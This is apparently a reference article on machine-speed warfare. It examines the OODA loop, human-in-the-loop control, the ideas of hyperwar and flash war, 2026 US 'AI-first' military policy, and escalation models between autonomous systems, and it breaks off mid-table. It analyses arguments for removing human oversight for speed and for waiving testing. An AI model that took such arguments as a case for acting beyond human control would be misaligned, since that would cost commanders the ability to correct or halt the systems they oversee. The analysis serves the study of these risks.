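# Machine-Speed Conflict: Who Controls the Tempo of Automated Warfare

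## Tempo and the two kinds of machine-speed conflict

Machine-speed conflict is fighting in which automated systems detect a threat, choose a response and carry it out faster than a person could. It already exists in limited forms. A warship's close-in gun can track and shoot down an incoming missile within seconds, and network defences can block an intrusion before an analyst has seen the alert. Armed forces are extending the same automation to drones, air defence and target selection, and researchers disagree about how this will affect control. Some expect the faster side to dictate the course of a war. Others fear that two fast sides will pull each other into a war that neither chose, and a third group doubts that machines will set the pace of a whole war at all. The central question is who can slow or stop the fighting, and much of the vocabulary used to discuss it predates the software.

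### Tempo and Boyd's loop

Tempo is the rate at which a side acts in a conflict, relative to the rate at which its opponent can respond. *Being Faster*, a chapter of the U.S. Marine Corps' manual on tactics, uses the Falklands war of 1982 to illustrate that relative speed matters more than absolute speed. British troops moved slowly over hard ground in foul weather, carrying much of their equipment on their backs, but they kept the initiative because the Argentine forces hardly moved once they had taken up their positions. A side can therefore gain tempo by slowing its enemy as well as by speeding up, and in an automated war, jamming the other side's radio links might help as much as having a faster computer.

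Military writers on tempo usually start from John Boyd (1927–1997), a US Air Force fighter pilot and instructor. One of his examples was the Korean air war, in which the Soviet-built MiG-15 climbed and accelerated faster than the American F-86 and held a better sustained turn. But the F-86 had powered hydraulic controls, which let its pilot switch manoeuvres sooner, and a bubble canopy, which let him see more. American pilots therefore drew the MiGs through a series of manoeuvres, gaining a little time at each change and using it to get into a better position. By the Marine Corps' account, they shot down about ten aircraft for each one they lost.

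Boyd generalised the pattern into a four-step cycle, usually called the OODA loop: observe, orient, decide, act. A combatant observes the surroundings, the enemy and its own forces, orients by forming a picture of what is going on, decides on a course of action, and acts. Because the action changes the situation, the combatant then has to observe again. Both sides run this cycle at once. If one side is consistently faster, its lead grows with every cycle, until the slower side is responding to a situation that no longer exists.

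Boyd's target is the opponent's mind. In a slide reproduced in *The Essence of Strategy* (Richards, 2017), he recommends operating at a faster tempo or rhythm than the adversary or, better still, getting "inside" the adversary's loop, so that the adversary cannot form a mental image that matches events. He used the Mongol invasion of Khwarazm in 1219–1220 as an example, which involved no fast machinery. The Mongol horsemen were outnumbered, but they rode in widely separated columns and, helped by propaganda and terror, seemed to their enemies to be everywhere.

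Boyd's idea is often reduced to the slogan "the shorter OODA loop always wins", which INFORMS (2010), the American operations-research society, calls an over-simplification. Boyd left little beyond briefing slides to check the slogan against. The Government of Canada's *The OODA Loop and the Half-Beat* (2023) offers a better reading, which treats each decision as a hypothesis and each action as a test of it. If the orientation is wrong, faster processing only leads to the wrong action sooner.

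Orientation is also the hardest step to hand to a machine, at least where the judgement is strategic. James Johnson's *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines* (2022) argues that AI cannot reliably replace people in understanding the strategic environment, and that its spread through armed forces makes human involvement more important. The article predates the most capable current systems, so its claim about reliability should be tested again. Whether or not that claim still holds, a side that speeds up every step of Boyd's loop except orientation may only make its mistakes sooner.

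Tempo also includes waiting. In their tactics manual, Marine Corps tacticians warn against springing an ambush before the enemy is fully inside it, and against counterattacking so early that the enemy falls back when it could have been cut off. The Marine Corps Association's *Adapt or Die* argues that the Corps' principal doctrine, which is separate from the tactics manual, treats time only as frequency and calls only for greater speed. According to the paper, the doctrine leaves out how long a conflict lasts, when the moments for decision come, and the order of events.

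### Decision time, travel time and the person in the loop

The pace of an exchange depends on decision time, which runs from detecting an event to ordering a response, and weapon travel time, which runs from launching a weapon to its effect. Automation shortens decision time but not weapon travel time. An intercontinental missile takes roughly half an hour to arrive no matter how quickly someone orders the launch. A jamming signal arrives almost at once, so decision time accounts for nearly all of the delay.

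For a defender, the two kinds of machine-speed conflict are linked. If radar detects a missile 30 kilometres away, flying at one kilometre a second, the crew has 30 seconds before it hits. If an interceptor needs 12 seconds to reach the missile, the crew has 18 seconds to decide whether to fire. A crew that needs a minute must let the system fire by itself or accept the hit. This is the plainest reason armed forces automate, and it has little to do with wanting to outpace an enemy.

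Three phrases describe where that leaves people:

- A person **in the loop** must approve each action before the system takes it.
- A person **on the loop** watches the system act and can stop it.
- With people **out of the loop**, the system acts and nobody is in a position to intervene.

The boundary between having a person on the loop and out of the loop is less clear than it looks. A supervisor's veto works only if the action takes longer than noticing it, understanding it and pressing the button. If the action is faster than that, a supervisor who is formally on the loop has no real control over it.

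Even when humans are "out of the loop", someone chose to switch the system on, in a certain place and within certain limits. Soldiers call this advance authority pre-delegation, and commanders gave it to subordinates long before they could give it to software. The U.S. Marine Corps gains speed by telling subordinates what to achieve and why, while leaving the method to them. If a lieutenant's orders no longer fit the situation, he or she can consider what the commander would have wanted. A designer who gives software the same latitude has to foresee when its instructions will no longer fit, or rely on the software to detect it.

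### Who can slow the fighting, and who can end it

None of these terms settles whether anybody controls a fast conflict. For that it helps to put three questions to any case. Can one side, without the other's consent,

- speed the conflict up?
- slow it down?
- end it?

A conflict is *steered* if one side can do all three, and *runaway* if no side can slow it or end it in time by its own decision. The test and both labels are original to this reference, but they borrow from an existing idea of control. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Conduct of Operations* describes control as ensuring, among other things, that an operation changes course "in a timely manner" when it needs to. NATO's term refers to a commander's authority over subordinate and cooperating organisations, whereas the three questions cover the whole exchange of fire, including the enemy's fire.

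Most of the difficulty lies in that extension. Any side can stop shooting, but if its enemy carries on, the conflict has not slowed and the side that stopped is losing. To slow a conflict on its own, a side needs either an enemy that fires only when fired at or the means to suppress one that fires regardless.

A government that could halt a war but chooses to keep fighting still controls it. The ability to speed up proves little about control, since nearly any side with unused weapons has it. But a side that cannot speed up is already at its limit and has to accept whatever pace the other sets.

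Many real conflicts fall between the two labels. In most wars, a side can scale back its fighting but cannot end the war alone, because that takes either a defeat or an agreement. A long war of attrition that neither government can end by itself is a different kind of problem, since leaders have weeks to think between steps. A more serious weakness of the test is that its answers are hard to know in advance, because a side often finds out whether it can stop a fight only by trying.

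Control of the tempo also depends on the level of the fighting, and people who cannot control the pace of an engagement can still control that of the campaign or the war. A single engagement may last seconds or minutes. A campaign, in NATO's definition, is a set of military operations planned and conducted to achieve a strategic objective, and a war may contain several. A ship's crew cannot slow an engagement in which its guns destroy a missile in four seconds, but the captain can sail out of range that evening and the government can open talks the next week.

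C2COE's *Speed of Relevance and Tempo in Multi-Domain Operations* (2026), from NATO's centre for command and control, separates the levels in a similar way. It assigns speed to "the sensor and the shooter" and tempo to the operational and strategic levels, where the quality and timing of assessments matter and compressing the decision itself changes nothing. This report uses tempo more broadly, applying it at every level. Under either definition, a kill chain (the sequence from finding a target to striking it) can close in near real time within a campaign whose pace is still set by staff meetings.

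Losing human control becomes alarming when it spreads from tactics to strategy. In *Hyperwar*, an excerpt from his 2023 book *Four Battlegrounds*, Paul Scharre distinguishes losing control of the tactical "micro" of how units manoeuvre from losing control of the war's strategic course. Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who became director of studies at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, imagines people who still choose whether to start a war but can no longer control its escalation, slow it down or end it when they want to.

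Commanders can lose control in two ways, which call for different remedies. In the first case, a commander may lose control of their own side's machines because a sensor misreads a target, a recall order never gets through, or events move too fast for the supervisor. Better testing and a reliable off-switch would help, and a state can arrange both on its own. In the second, each side's machines may do exactly what their owners specified, but their responses to each other produce an escalation nobody ordered. A state can't rule this out by testing its own machines, because the escalation also depends on how the enemy's machines respond.

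### Hyperwar and flash war

Two words dominate writing on the subject, and neither lines up neatly with steered or runaway conflict.

John Allen, a retired Marine general, and Amir Husain, who ran an AI company, gave "hyperwar" its present sense in a 2017 article for the US Naval Institute's magazine *Proceedings*. They acknowledged that the word was older. Earlier writers had applied it, for instance, to the 1991 air campaign against Iraq, which gave Iraqi forces no pause to recover. The American Security Project, a Washington think tank, quotes the 2017 definition, under which human decision-making is almost entirely absent from the observe-orient-decide-act loop. In the Indian defence magazine *Force*, Husain and Allen describe hyperwar as minimising human decision-making in "the vast majority of processes traditionally required to wage war".

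That definition rests on the share of decisions that machines make. It leaves open who controls the result, though its inventors mostly assumed that commanders would. In August 2017, Husain told the defence-technology outlet C4ISRNET that the loop would shrink until people could hardly stay in it "in most places", but that commanders would still supply the intent and humans would still choose whether to start hostilities. He also worried that too little human control too soon would compromise safety, and that too much would leave a force vulnerable to a faster enemy.

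Allen and Husain (2021), in *AI Will Change War*, put more emphasis on speed. Allen now defined hyperwar as the acceleration of conflict through advancing technologies, and he urged American leaders to move through Boyd's decision loop fast enough to cause an opponent's "moral collapse". This is Boyd's argument with decision time reduced to nearly zero, and it assumes that the faster side knows what it is trying to achieve.

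Scharre uses "hyperwar" in nearly the opposite sense, as a danger to avoid rather than a source of advantage. He cites Allen and Husain's hyperwar as the American counterpart of an idea from Chen Hanghui of the Chinese army's Army Command College, who foresaw a battlefield "singularity" at which the human brain can no longer follow events and people must give up most decisions to machines. Scharre thought such warfare "beyond human control" was unlikely in the near or even the middle term. A reader who meets "hyperwar" in a policy paper therefore needs to check whether the writer is recommending it or warning against it.

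Scharre popularised the term "flash war" in 2018, by analogy with the flash crash of May 2010, when US share prices plunged and largely recovered within minutes as automated traders reacted to one another. The fourth part of his book *Army of None* is titled "Flash War" and opens with a chapter on an arms race in speed. In Foreign Policy (2018), he noted that stock exchanges have circuit breakers, rules that halt trading automatically when a price moves too quickly, but battlefields have none. Speaking later to the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he described interactions so fast that they escalate "in ways that humans really struggle to control".

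The term "flash war" can also describe a conflict without fully autonomous weapons. Price, Walker and Wiley (2018), three American officers writing in the journal *PRISM*, imagined such a war between the United States and China in 2024. It ends in a limited nuclear exchange, and afterwards nobody is sure what caused it. Neither side has deployed fully autonomous weapons, and national leaders authorise the nuclear strikes themselves. The story is fiction and isn't evidence of how likely such a war is, but it shows that a person can stay in the loop for the gravest orders without anyone understanding how the war reached that point.

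### A border clash, automated once and then twice

Suppose, using invented figures, that two neighbours, A and B, each fly six armed drones along a disputed ridge. The patrols keep about 900 metres apart and their missiles fly at 300 metres a second, so weapon travel time is three seconds. A human crew needs 40 seconds to notice a shot, work out what happened and order a reply. B keeps human crews in the loop. A uses software that decides in half a second, with a commander on the loop. A's response rule, which sets how strongly it responds to an attack, is to fire one shot for each shot received.

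One afternoon a nervous B crew fires and destroys an A drone. A's software returns fire, and its missile lands three and a half seconds later. B's next shot cannot land for another 43 seconds. During that gap A's software has no new attack to respond to, so it holds fire, and A's commander, who thinks no faster than B's crew, has just enough time to choose what to do next. The commander can order the drones to fire without waiting for provocation, pull them back behind the ridge, or have them destroy B's five remaining aircraft, which would take less than 20 seconds at three and a half seconds each. The engagement is steered, because A can speed it up, slow it or end it without B's agreement. The wider dispute may not be, because B's government may shell the ridge the next morning.

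A could still lose control of its own machines without B's technology playing any part. If a fault made the software classify radar clutter as incoming missiles, or if jamming cut the link that carries the order to withdraw, the machines would keep fighting and A's commander would be unable to stop them.

Now B buys the same software and gives it the same rule. The first shot draws a reply in three and a half seconds, and that reply draws another. Either commander needs 40 seconds to understand the first launch and order a halt. By then eleven missiles have landed, and if all of them hit, only one of the twelve drones is still flying. Nothing malfunctioned, and neither government asked for more than one shot in return for one. A's commander used to have time to decide only because B was slow to respond, and has now lost control even though nothing on A's side has changed.

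With these two rules, an earlier halt would have worked, because once A stopped firing, B's software would have had nothing to respond to. But B might have told its system to treat any armed drone near the line as a target. In that case, a halt would only have let B destroy A's remaining aircraft. Whether A can slow the fight depends on an instruction that B wrote and that A has probably never seen.

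The clash ends in under a minute because the drones run out. If artillery on both sides still waits for a human order, each government has lost all or most of a patrol but has time to think. This is a runaway engagement within a campaign that the governments can still halt. If both sides have set their artillery to fire automatically on the drones' launch sites, the next exchange begins before either government has heard about the first.

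## The case that the faster side controls the war

Many soldiers and defence officials believe that the faster side will control a machine-speed war. The bluntest version of this view comes from the military historian James Lacey, who predicts in *Humanity's Last Order* (2026) that AI will run the decisive early engagements of wars after 2030, and that any country insisting on people in the loop, or even on it, "will lose". His prediction depends on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do every cognitive task as well as a person. Others think speed already decides some contests, even with today's software.

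### From a head start to control

Proponents apply Boyd's loop, which he used to describe a duel between pilots, to a whole war. They argue that, as in the duel, the faster side acts before its opponent has grasped the situation, and that the situation has changed by the time the opponent responds. With a big enough lead, they argue, the faster side can also choose when and where to fight, and can stop when it has what it wants.

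In a hypothetical example, one army needs 10 minutes to find and strike a target, and its enemy needs an hour. At noon the slower army spots one of the faster army's rocket batteries. The slower army's shells arrive at one o'clock, and by then the faster army has had time for six decisions. It can use one to move the battery and the other five to hit the slower army's guns, its supply trucks and the headquarters still working on the noon report.

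If the slower side's decision cycle lasts *s* minutes and the faster side's lasts *f*, the faster side makes *s/f* decisions for each one its opponent makes. Its advantage depends only on this ratio, so the faster army could double its advantage by cutting its cycle from ten minutes to five, and the slower army could cancel that gain by cutting its own from sixty to thirty.

The arithmetic applies only to targets that move or change. A bridge does not move between noon and one o'clock, so the slower army can still hit it. Speed therefore matters less in a war over fixed targets such as ports, power stations and airfields than in a war between mobile forces.

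The argument is weakest where it moves from choosing the fights to ending them. Even if a fast army can leave a battlefield before the enemy's reply lands, the enemy can keep shelling a town within range of its guns. Speed ends the shelling only if the faster side uses it to destroy the guns, or if the enemy's leaders decide that they have lost. Allen's talk of an opponent's "moral collapse" matters to the argument because, without a collapse of some kind, the faster side controls individual engagements but still depends on its enemy to end the war.

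### The American and Chinese versions

In 2018, a year after their first article on hyperwar, Allen and Husain wrote in a second one for the U.S. Naval Institute that the benefits of tightening the decision loop "cannot be overlooked or ignored". They attributed the speed almost equally to AI that analyses intelligence in near real time and AI that helps commanders decide. An army could therefore fight a hyperwar while people still operated many of its weapons.

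They also expected speed to make up for numbers. They argued that for most of history, the side that could field the larger force for longer won conventional wars. Autonomous systems weaken that rule, so a small, rich state such as Qatar or the United Arab Emirates might project power far beyond what its population would suggest.

Elsewhere, Husain and Allen write that machines can make "thousands of individual decisions" at once without further instructions. This can matter more than speed. A staff that takes ten minutes per target handles six an hour, while software that works at the same pace on twenty targets at once handles 120.

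The 2018 article asserts these gains without measuring them. Its most detailed combat example is an attack by thirteen drones on a Russian air base in Syria, which the Russians defeated with anti-aircraft guns and electronic warfare. Allen and Husain reasonably ask what a larger attack under better AI control would have done, but their main claim remains a forecast.

In Chen Hanghui's account of a battlefield "singularity", generals can no longer follow what is happening, so armies must hand control to machines whether or not they expect to gain an advantage. His idea supports the case for speed only if one side makes the handover sooner or does it better. If both armies reach the singularity together, neither side's generals can follow the fighting.

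Chen's forecast is not settled Chinese doctrine. An analysis published by the China Aerospace Studies Institute, a US Air Force research centre, attributes the expectation to "certain" thinkers in the People's Liberation Army (PLA). In the journal *PRISM*, Elsa Kania, an American specialist on the PLA, describes another strand of Chinese thinking, in which autonomous weapons play a prominent part and commanders direct them through "brain-machine integration". The hope seems to be that this would speed up commanders enough to keep pace with the machines.

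### What the Pentagon's "AI-first" strategy asks for

A version of this argument is now US policy. The Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, issued its *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* on 9 January. In it, Secretary Pete Hegseth tells the armed forces to become an "AI-first" fighting force and, under the heading "Speed Wins", describes military AI as a race for the foreseeable future. He writes that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is how closely an AI system does what its users intend.

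His orders are specific:

- The department's AI office must report monthly on how quickly each of seven "pace-setting projects" deploys its software and how long its operational cycles take.
- Forces must receive the newest commercial AI models within 30 days of public release, and the department must treat this as a primary criterion when it buys them.
- A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" may waive any requirement that is not in statute. Hegseth's list of possible barriers includes testing and certification.
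- A project called Open Arsenal is to turn intelligence into weapons "in hours not years".

The AI office has since changed its name, according to Soldier Systems Daily's *Department of War Redesignates CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026).

Most of these orders concern how fast the department buys, approves and updates software, not combat tempo. An army could install a new model every month and still take a day to approve an air strike. Agent Network, which covers work "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", comes closest to addressing combat tempo. According to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, the project's software agents scan intelligence continuously and give commanders options "within seconds", but do not select or strike targets on their own. So the United States is automating much of the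 observing and orienting while leaving the decision to a person, and Lacey expects that arrangement to lose.

President Trump went further on adoption in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June. The memorandum orders agencies to adopt AI faster, but also to make sure that it is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes this as a shift in priority from cautious governance to speed of adoption. The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action, which covers a commander's control over his or her own machines but not over the exchange with the enemy's.

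Trump also gave the Department of Defense 90 days to update its main rule on autonomous weapons, *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). According to the department's summary, the rule's central requirement is that designs allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". An official quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* claimed that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop", but "appropriate levels" is a looser standard. If the directive required a person to approve every shot, the Navy could not use the automatic mode on its own warships.

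The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, thinks the directive locates autonomy in the wrong place. Its *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the whole kill chain as a weapon system. Software like Agent Network would then count as part of a weapon even though a person gives the order to fire.

Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September. "The pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it," he said (The Straits Times, *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*). *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a plan for the command to reach its first working capability by 1 October 2027, although Congress must authorise a new command of this kind. Its approved mission stresses large numbers of cheap unmanned systems and "winning the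 cost exchange". If the command works as planned, its advantage may come as much from mass as from quick decisions.

### Where speed already works: missile defence

The best evidence for this view comes from ships. A missile flying five metres above the sea stays below the horizon of a radar mounted 15 metres up until it is about 25 kilometres away. At twice the speed of sound, it covers that distance in under 40 seconds.

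The US Navy's Aegis system links a warship's radars, computers and missiles. Its "auto-special" mode leaves the launch to the machine, and an engagement runs roughly like this:

1. Before any threat appears, the captain and crew settle which kinds of object the system may fire at, using features such as speed, height and heading, and switch the mode on.
2. The radar picks up an object and tracks it.
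3. The computer compares the track with the crew's criteria.
4. If the track fits, the system launches an interceptor without waiting for an order.
5. The crew watches and can abort.

*Army of None* describes Aegis as otherwise operating by itself in this mode. The crew still makes the important decision, but before the attack. A captain can turn the mode on when expecting missiles and leave it off when passing through a strait full of airliners. The power to abort is less useful, because the interceptor may hit before anyone spots a mistake.

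Other defences work on the same principle. The Phalanx gun, fitted to many warships, uses its own radar to find, track and shoot at whatever gets past the ship's missiles. On land, Patriot batteries can also fire automatically, and in 2003 they shot down allied aircraft in Iraq. *Army of None* also gives an offensive example, the Israeli Harpy drone. Its operators limit it to a chosen area and to enemy radars, and it circles there and attacks any radar it finds.

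These systems show that a force can fight faster than people can think and still keep to limits people have set. They work because the task is narrow. Few harmless objects fly at a warship at twice the speed of sound, so a short list of criteria separates most threats from everything else. A system choosing targets in a city would need far more elaborate criteria and face far more unforeseen cases.

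A ship that destroys every incoming missile does not control the pace of the battle, because the attacker chose when to fire and can fire again tomorrow. Fast defence is valuable because it stops the enemy from gaining control of the engagement, but proponents of this view make the stronger claim that the faster side controls the war.

### The argument from cyber defence

The most recent version of the case concerns computer networks. In 2026 an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, an American national-security outlet, argued that AI can cut the time for observing and orienting to almost nothing, but that as long as a person handles the "decide" step, "the cycle runs at human speed". An opponent who removes the person would be faster by orders of magnitude.

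The article takes its figures from the Zero Day Clock, which a coalition of cybersecurity researchers maintains. The Clock tracks the average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and the first observed attack that exploits it:

| Average time from disclosure to first exploit | When it fell to that level |
|---|---|
| One year | About 2021 |
| One month | 2025 |
| One week | 2026 |
| One day | 2026 |
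| One hour | Projected for later in 2026 |
| One minute | Projected for 2028 |

The trend is steep, but the figures measure the time until the first attack anywhere in the world, and most networks have longer before somebody attacks them. They also do not show how much of a defender's delay comes from human approval rather than from testing a patch and installing it on thousands of machines.

If approval takes an hour and the gap between a flaw's disclosure and an attack is a day, approval uses about 4 per cent of the available time, so removing it would hardly help. If the gap shrinks to an hour, approval uses all of it. For a single flaw, the argument therefore relies more on projected gaps than on those already reached.

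The case for speed is stronger when software has many flaws. The article cites a report by Anthropic's security researchers that the company's Claude model had found more than 500 serious vulnerabilities in widely used open-source software. At an hour each, one reviewer would need over twelve working weeks to approve the fixes, while attackers don't have to wait for approval. The article also quotes the researcher Sean Heelan's view that a capable state's output of exploits now depends on how much AI processing it can pay for, rather than how many skilled hackers it can recruit.

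According to the article, a human reviewer who repeats the machine's analysis cancels most of the time saved, and one who approves without checking adds little protection. But the article acknowledges that in some work reviewers still catch real errors, including obvious ones that AI is bad at noticing.

A third option is to approve whole classes of action in advance, as a ship's captain does. A hospital could let its software disconnect an infected laptop immediately but require a person's consent before it shuts down the intensive-care network. This removes the delay for actions where a mistake would do little harm, while keeping a person involved in the riskier ones. The cyber case transfers poorly to weapons because a missile strike, unlike disconnecting a laptop, can't be undone. The article itself describes the case for removing people as harder to make for lethal force.

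### What follows for command and deterrence

If this view is right, commanders will do most of their work before the shooting starts. They will supply what Husain and Allen call "broad, high-level inputs", and the machines will plan, act and adapt. To keep a war under control, these inputs must cover the objective and also what the machines may attack, where, for how long and with how much ammunition, and what should make them stop.

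Deciding in advance is harder than giving orders during a battle, because the commander has to foresee situations instead of watching them unfold. Lacey accepts this and argues that if machines do the fighting, officers will need as deep an understanding of war as they can get. He calls this counterintuitive, but it follows from making decisions earlier. Software may carry out a poor instruction a thousand times before anyone reads the first report, while a commander in a slower war can correct a poor order the same afternoon.

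On this view, an attack that the defender will blunt at once is not worth making. Strategists use the term deterrence by denial for discouraging an attack by making it likely to fail, without having to threaten punishment. In the simplest model, an attack is worth making if *pV* is greater than *C*, where *p* is its chance of success, *V* is the value of success and *C* is the cost of the attack. If *V* is 100 and *C* is 30, an attacker with a 60 per cent chance of success expects to gain 30. If a faster defence cuts that chance to 10 per cent, the attacker expects to lose 20 and has a reason not to attack.

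For this to work, the attacker has to know about the defence and believe in it. A navy can invite foreign officers to watch a missile test, but it is hard to prove how well software reacts without also showing an enemy how to beat it. The calculation also assumes that speed helps the defender more than the attacker. If fast machines are better at launching surprise attacks than at stopping them, *p* goes up.

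The January strategy does not make this argument. Its one line on deterrence describes Project Grant, which is supposed to replace "static postures and speculation" with "dynamic pressure with interpretable results". That sounds more like probing an opponent and studying the response than standing ready to blunt an attack.

### If the opponent is just as fast

The main objection to this case is that it assumes a slower opponent. In the drone clash on the ridge, A lost its advantage as soon as B bought A's software, which brought *s/f* down to one.

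In their U.S. Naval Institute article, Allen and Husain concede that near-peer rivals "will not sit on the sidelines for long", and they leave open whether hyperwar will bring more conflict and "escalatory reprisals". They propose staying ahead by investing in research to build the "10X" advantage that General Mark Milley, then the US Army's chief of staff, had called for.

That argument has two problems. First, they write in the same article that relative advantage can shift quickly, because value is moving to things that are "ephemeral and easily replicable". Software fits that description, so a lead based on it is unlikely to last. Second, a tenfold lead in decision time matters less the faster both sides already are. On the ridge, a missile takes three seconds to arrive. Cutting decision time from 40 seconds to 4 shortens the whole response from 43 seconds to 7, but cutting it from 0.5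 seconds to 0.05 shortens the response only from 3.5 seconds to 3.05.

The Department of War's strategy suggests a better reply. Hegseth wants units to try AI in the field, report back within days and push updates "faster than the enemy can adapt". Two drones might react equally quickly, but if one side corrects its software every night and the other every month, the first will soon know the other's mistakes and be able to exploit them. This is Boyd's argument about the loop, applied to programmers instead of pilots. It is plausible, and it doesn't depend on being faster in any single exchange.

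Better software raises a side's chances of winning tomorrow's engagement and may let its leaders set the pace of a campaign, but it doesn't help them halt an exchange that is already running and will be over in a minute. Frequent updates also leave less time for testing, which Hegseth has listed among the possible barriers to remove. The side that learns fastest could therefore also know the least about how its newest software will behave.

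The remaining reply is that a country has no choice. Even if a lead can't last, falling behind would be worse, and an opponent may not limit itself by keeping a person in the decision. The Cipher Brief's article and Lacey both rely on this argument. Scharre noticed the same reasoning in 2018 in *Army of None*, where he wrote that the main rationale for fully autonomous weapons seemed to be "the assumption that others might do so" and warned that it could become a self-fulfilling prophecy.

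The reply is a strong reason to automate. A country facing a faster enemy is better off matching that enemy's speed than falling victim to it, even if both would have preferred to stay slow. But a country that automates for this reason is trying to avoid being controlled, and has given up the claim that its speed will put it in charge.

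## The case that interacting machines escape both sides

Writers on flash war expect that once both sides have automated, neither will be in charge. They do not dispute that a fast army can dominate a slow one. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (2017), Jürgen Altmann, a physicist at the Technical University of Dortmund, and Frank Sauer, a political scientist at the Bundeswehr University in Munich, accept that the escalation they fear would not occur if the enemy had no autonomous weapons. Their argument, like Scharre's in *Army of None*, concerns conflict between two fast sides.

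Ulrike Franke made a short version of this case in *Flash Wars*, published in 2018 by the European Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank. She describes one automated system reacting to another, a third reacting to that, and the chain continuing faster than people can follow, as in a flash crash.

### How two working systems can start a fight

Altmann and Sauer's main example is a political crisis in which two governments think war may be close and their swarms of armed drones are near each other. The software has a fraction of a second to judge whether an attack has begun, because a swarm that waits may not survive to reply. The swarm can then dodge or shoot back. The software might mistake a glint of sunlight for a rocket flame, or a malfunction or sudden move by the other swarm for an attack.

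Suppose a glint of light makes A's drones scatter. B's software treats the sudden dispersal as preparation for an attack and turns B's drones to face them. A's software detects weapons pointing at its drones and fires. A's programmers meant the scattering as protection and B's meant the turn as a precaution, so an engineer who reviewed either program alone might well approve it.

Testing is unlikely to catch the problem, because each army has to guess at its rival's secret software. Altmann and Sauer say nobody could test or train for such interactions beforehand. That is slightly too strong. An army can test its software against many guesses, but it cannot know whether the right one is among them.

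Even full knowledge of both programs may not be enough to predict the result of a fight between them. *Army of None* describes an experiment in which researchers from the US Naval Postgraduate School flew ten drones against ten over California, with simulated shots. Both teams had identical aircraft and ran the same simple algorithm. One team, Red, led the first round by four kills to two before the swarms fell into a stalemate, tied the second three all, and won the third seven to four. The programmer had designed the software for both sides but still had to fly the rounds to find out the scores. The experiment supports the flash-war argument only indirectly, because it concerned who would win a fight, not whether one would start.

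Heather Roff, then a researcher at Arizona State University, told Scharre that she worried more about networks of weapons than about single ones. She imagined automated patrols on both sides of the border between India and Pakistan, allowed to escalate in self-defence and linked to other systems. A local mistake could spread through those links to a larger force within moments.

Governments can write rules that clash even when no software is involved. In 2013 China flew a drone over the Senkaku Islands, which both China and Japan claim, and Japan sent a fighter to intercept it. Japan then announced that it would shoot down drones entering its territory, a tougher rule than it applied to aircraft with crews. China answered that it would treat such an attack as an act of war and "strike back". If both governments did as they said, a drone flight would lead to a shootdown and then to retaliation.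 People would have to carry out each step and could still decide not to, whereas software would carry out both rules as written.

### A model of the exchange

A simple model, offered only as an illustration, shows how the strength and the speed of replies combine. Give the first hostile act a strength of one. Each reply is *k* times as strong as the act before it, replies come every *t* seconds, and people step in after *H* seconds. By then there have been *H/t* replies, so the exchange has reached a level of

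*k* to the power *H/t*.

If people need a minute to step in, the model gives these levels:

| Strength of each reply relative to the last (*k*) | One reply a minute | One reply every ten seconds | One reply a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.53 | 0.002 |
| 1.0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.8 | 304 |
| 1.2 | 1.2 | 3.0 | about 56,000 |

Whether a clash grows depends on the response rule, and speed determines whether people can stop it in time. When *k* is 1.1 and the machines reply once a minute, the clash is barely larger than the act that started it by the time people step in. If the machines reply once a second, it is already about 304 times as large as that act. When *k* is 0.9, the exchange dies out, and faster replies only end it sooner.

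*k* can reach 1.1 even if neither government is aggressive. If two armies both intend to match each blow exactly, but each overestimates the last blow by 10 per cent, every reply will be 10 per cent stronger than the one before.

The two sides may also follow different rules. If A's replies are *a* times as strong as B's last act, and B's are *b* times as strong as A's, each full round multiplies the level by *a* times *b*. This happened to two booksellers on Amazon in 2011. According to *Army of None*, one seller's software set its price for a biology book at 0.9983 times its competitor's, and the competitor's software set its own at 1.270589 times the first seller's. Multiplying the two gives about 1.27, so both prices rose by roughly 27 per cent a day. At that rate, a book priced at $135 passes $23 million in 51 days. The more expensive copy reached $23,698,655.93 before anyone noticed.

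The first seller's rule was restrained, since it always undercut the competitor only slightly, but that made no difference. The exchange was also slow, with only one round a day, but nobody looked for weeks, so *H* was very long. In the model, slow machines without supervision are as dangerous as fast, supervised ones.

The model leaves out limited weapon stocks, possible changes in a response rule as losses mount, and weapon travel time, which limits how short *t* can be. On the ridge, where a reply took 3.5 seconds, 17 replies fit into a minute, and a *k* of 1.1 would multiply the first act by about five, not 304. ECFR points out that cyberspace has no such physical limits, so the right-hand column of the table fits an exchange between computer networks better than one between missile batteries. The clash on the ridge also shows that a conflict can escape both sides' control without growing,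 since firing one shot for each shot received gives a *k* of exactly one.

The slower side limits how fast an exchange of replies can go. If one side answers in a second and the other takes 59, only two replies fit into a minute, and at a *k* of 1.1 the second reply is 21 per cent larger than the first act. Either government could therefore slow the exchange on its own by delaying its replies. But on the ridge, B's slowness left its drones defenceless against A.

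### Why governments that want to keep people remove them

In March 2016 Bob Work, then US deputy secretary of defense, said that the United States would not let machines make lethal decisions, except in fields such as cyber and electronic warfare, where events happen faster than people can react. As Altmann and Sauer report, he added that a competitor might be more willing to delegate to machines and that the United States would then have to decide how to compete, though he did not claim to have an answer.

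His difficulty can be modeled as a game between two governments. Each chooses whether to keep people in the decision to fire or remove them, without knowing what the other will do. The invented numbers below show how much each government values each outcome, with A's value first and higher numbers better.

| | B keeps people | B removes people |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps people** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A removes people** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

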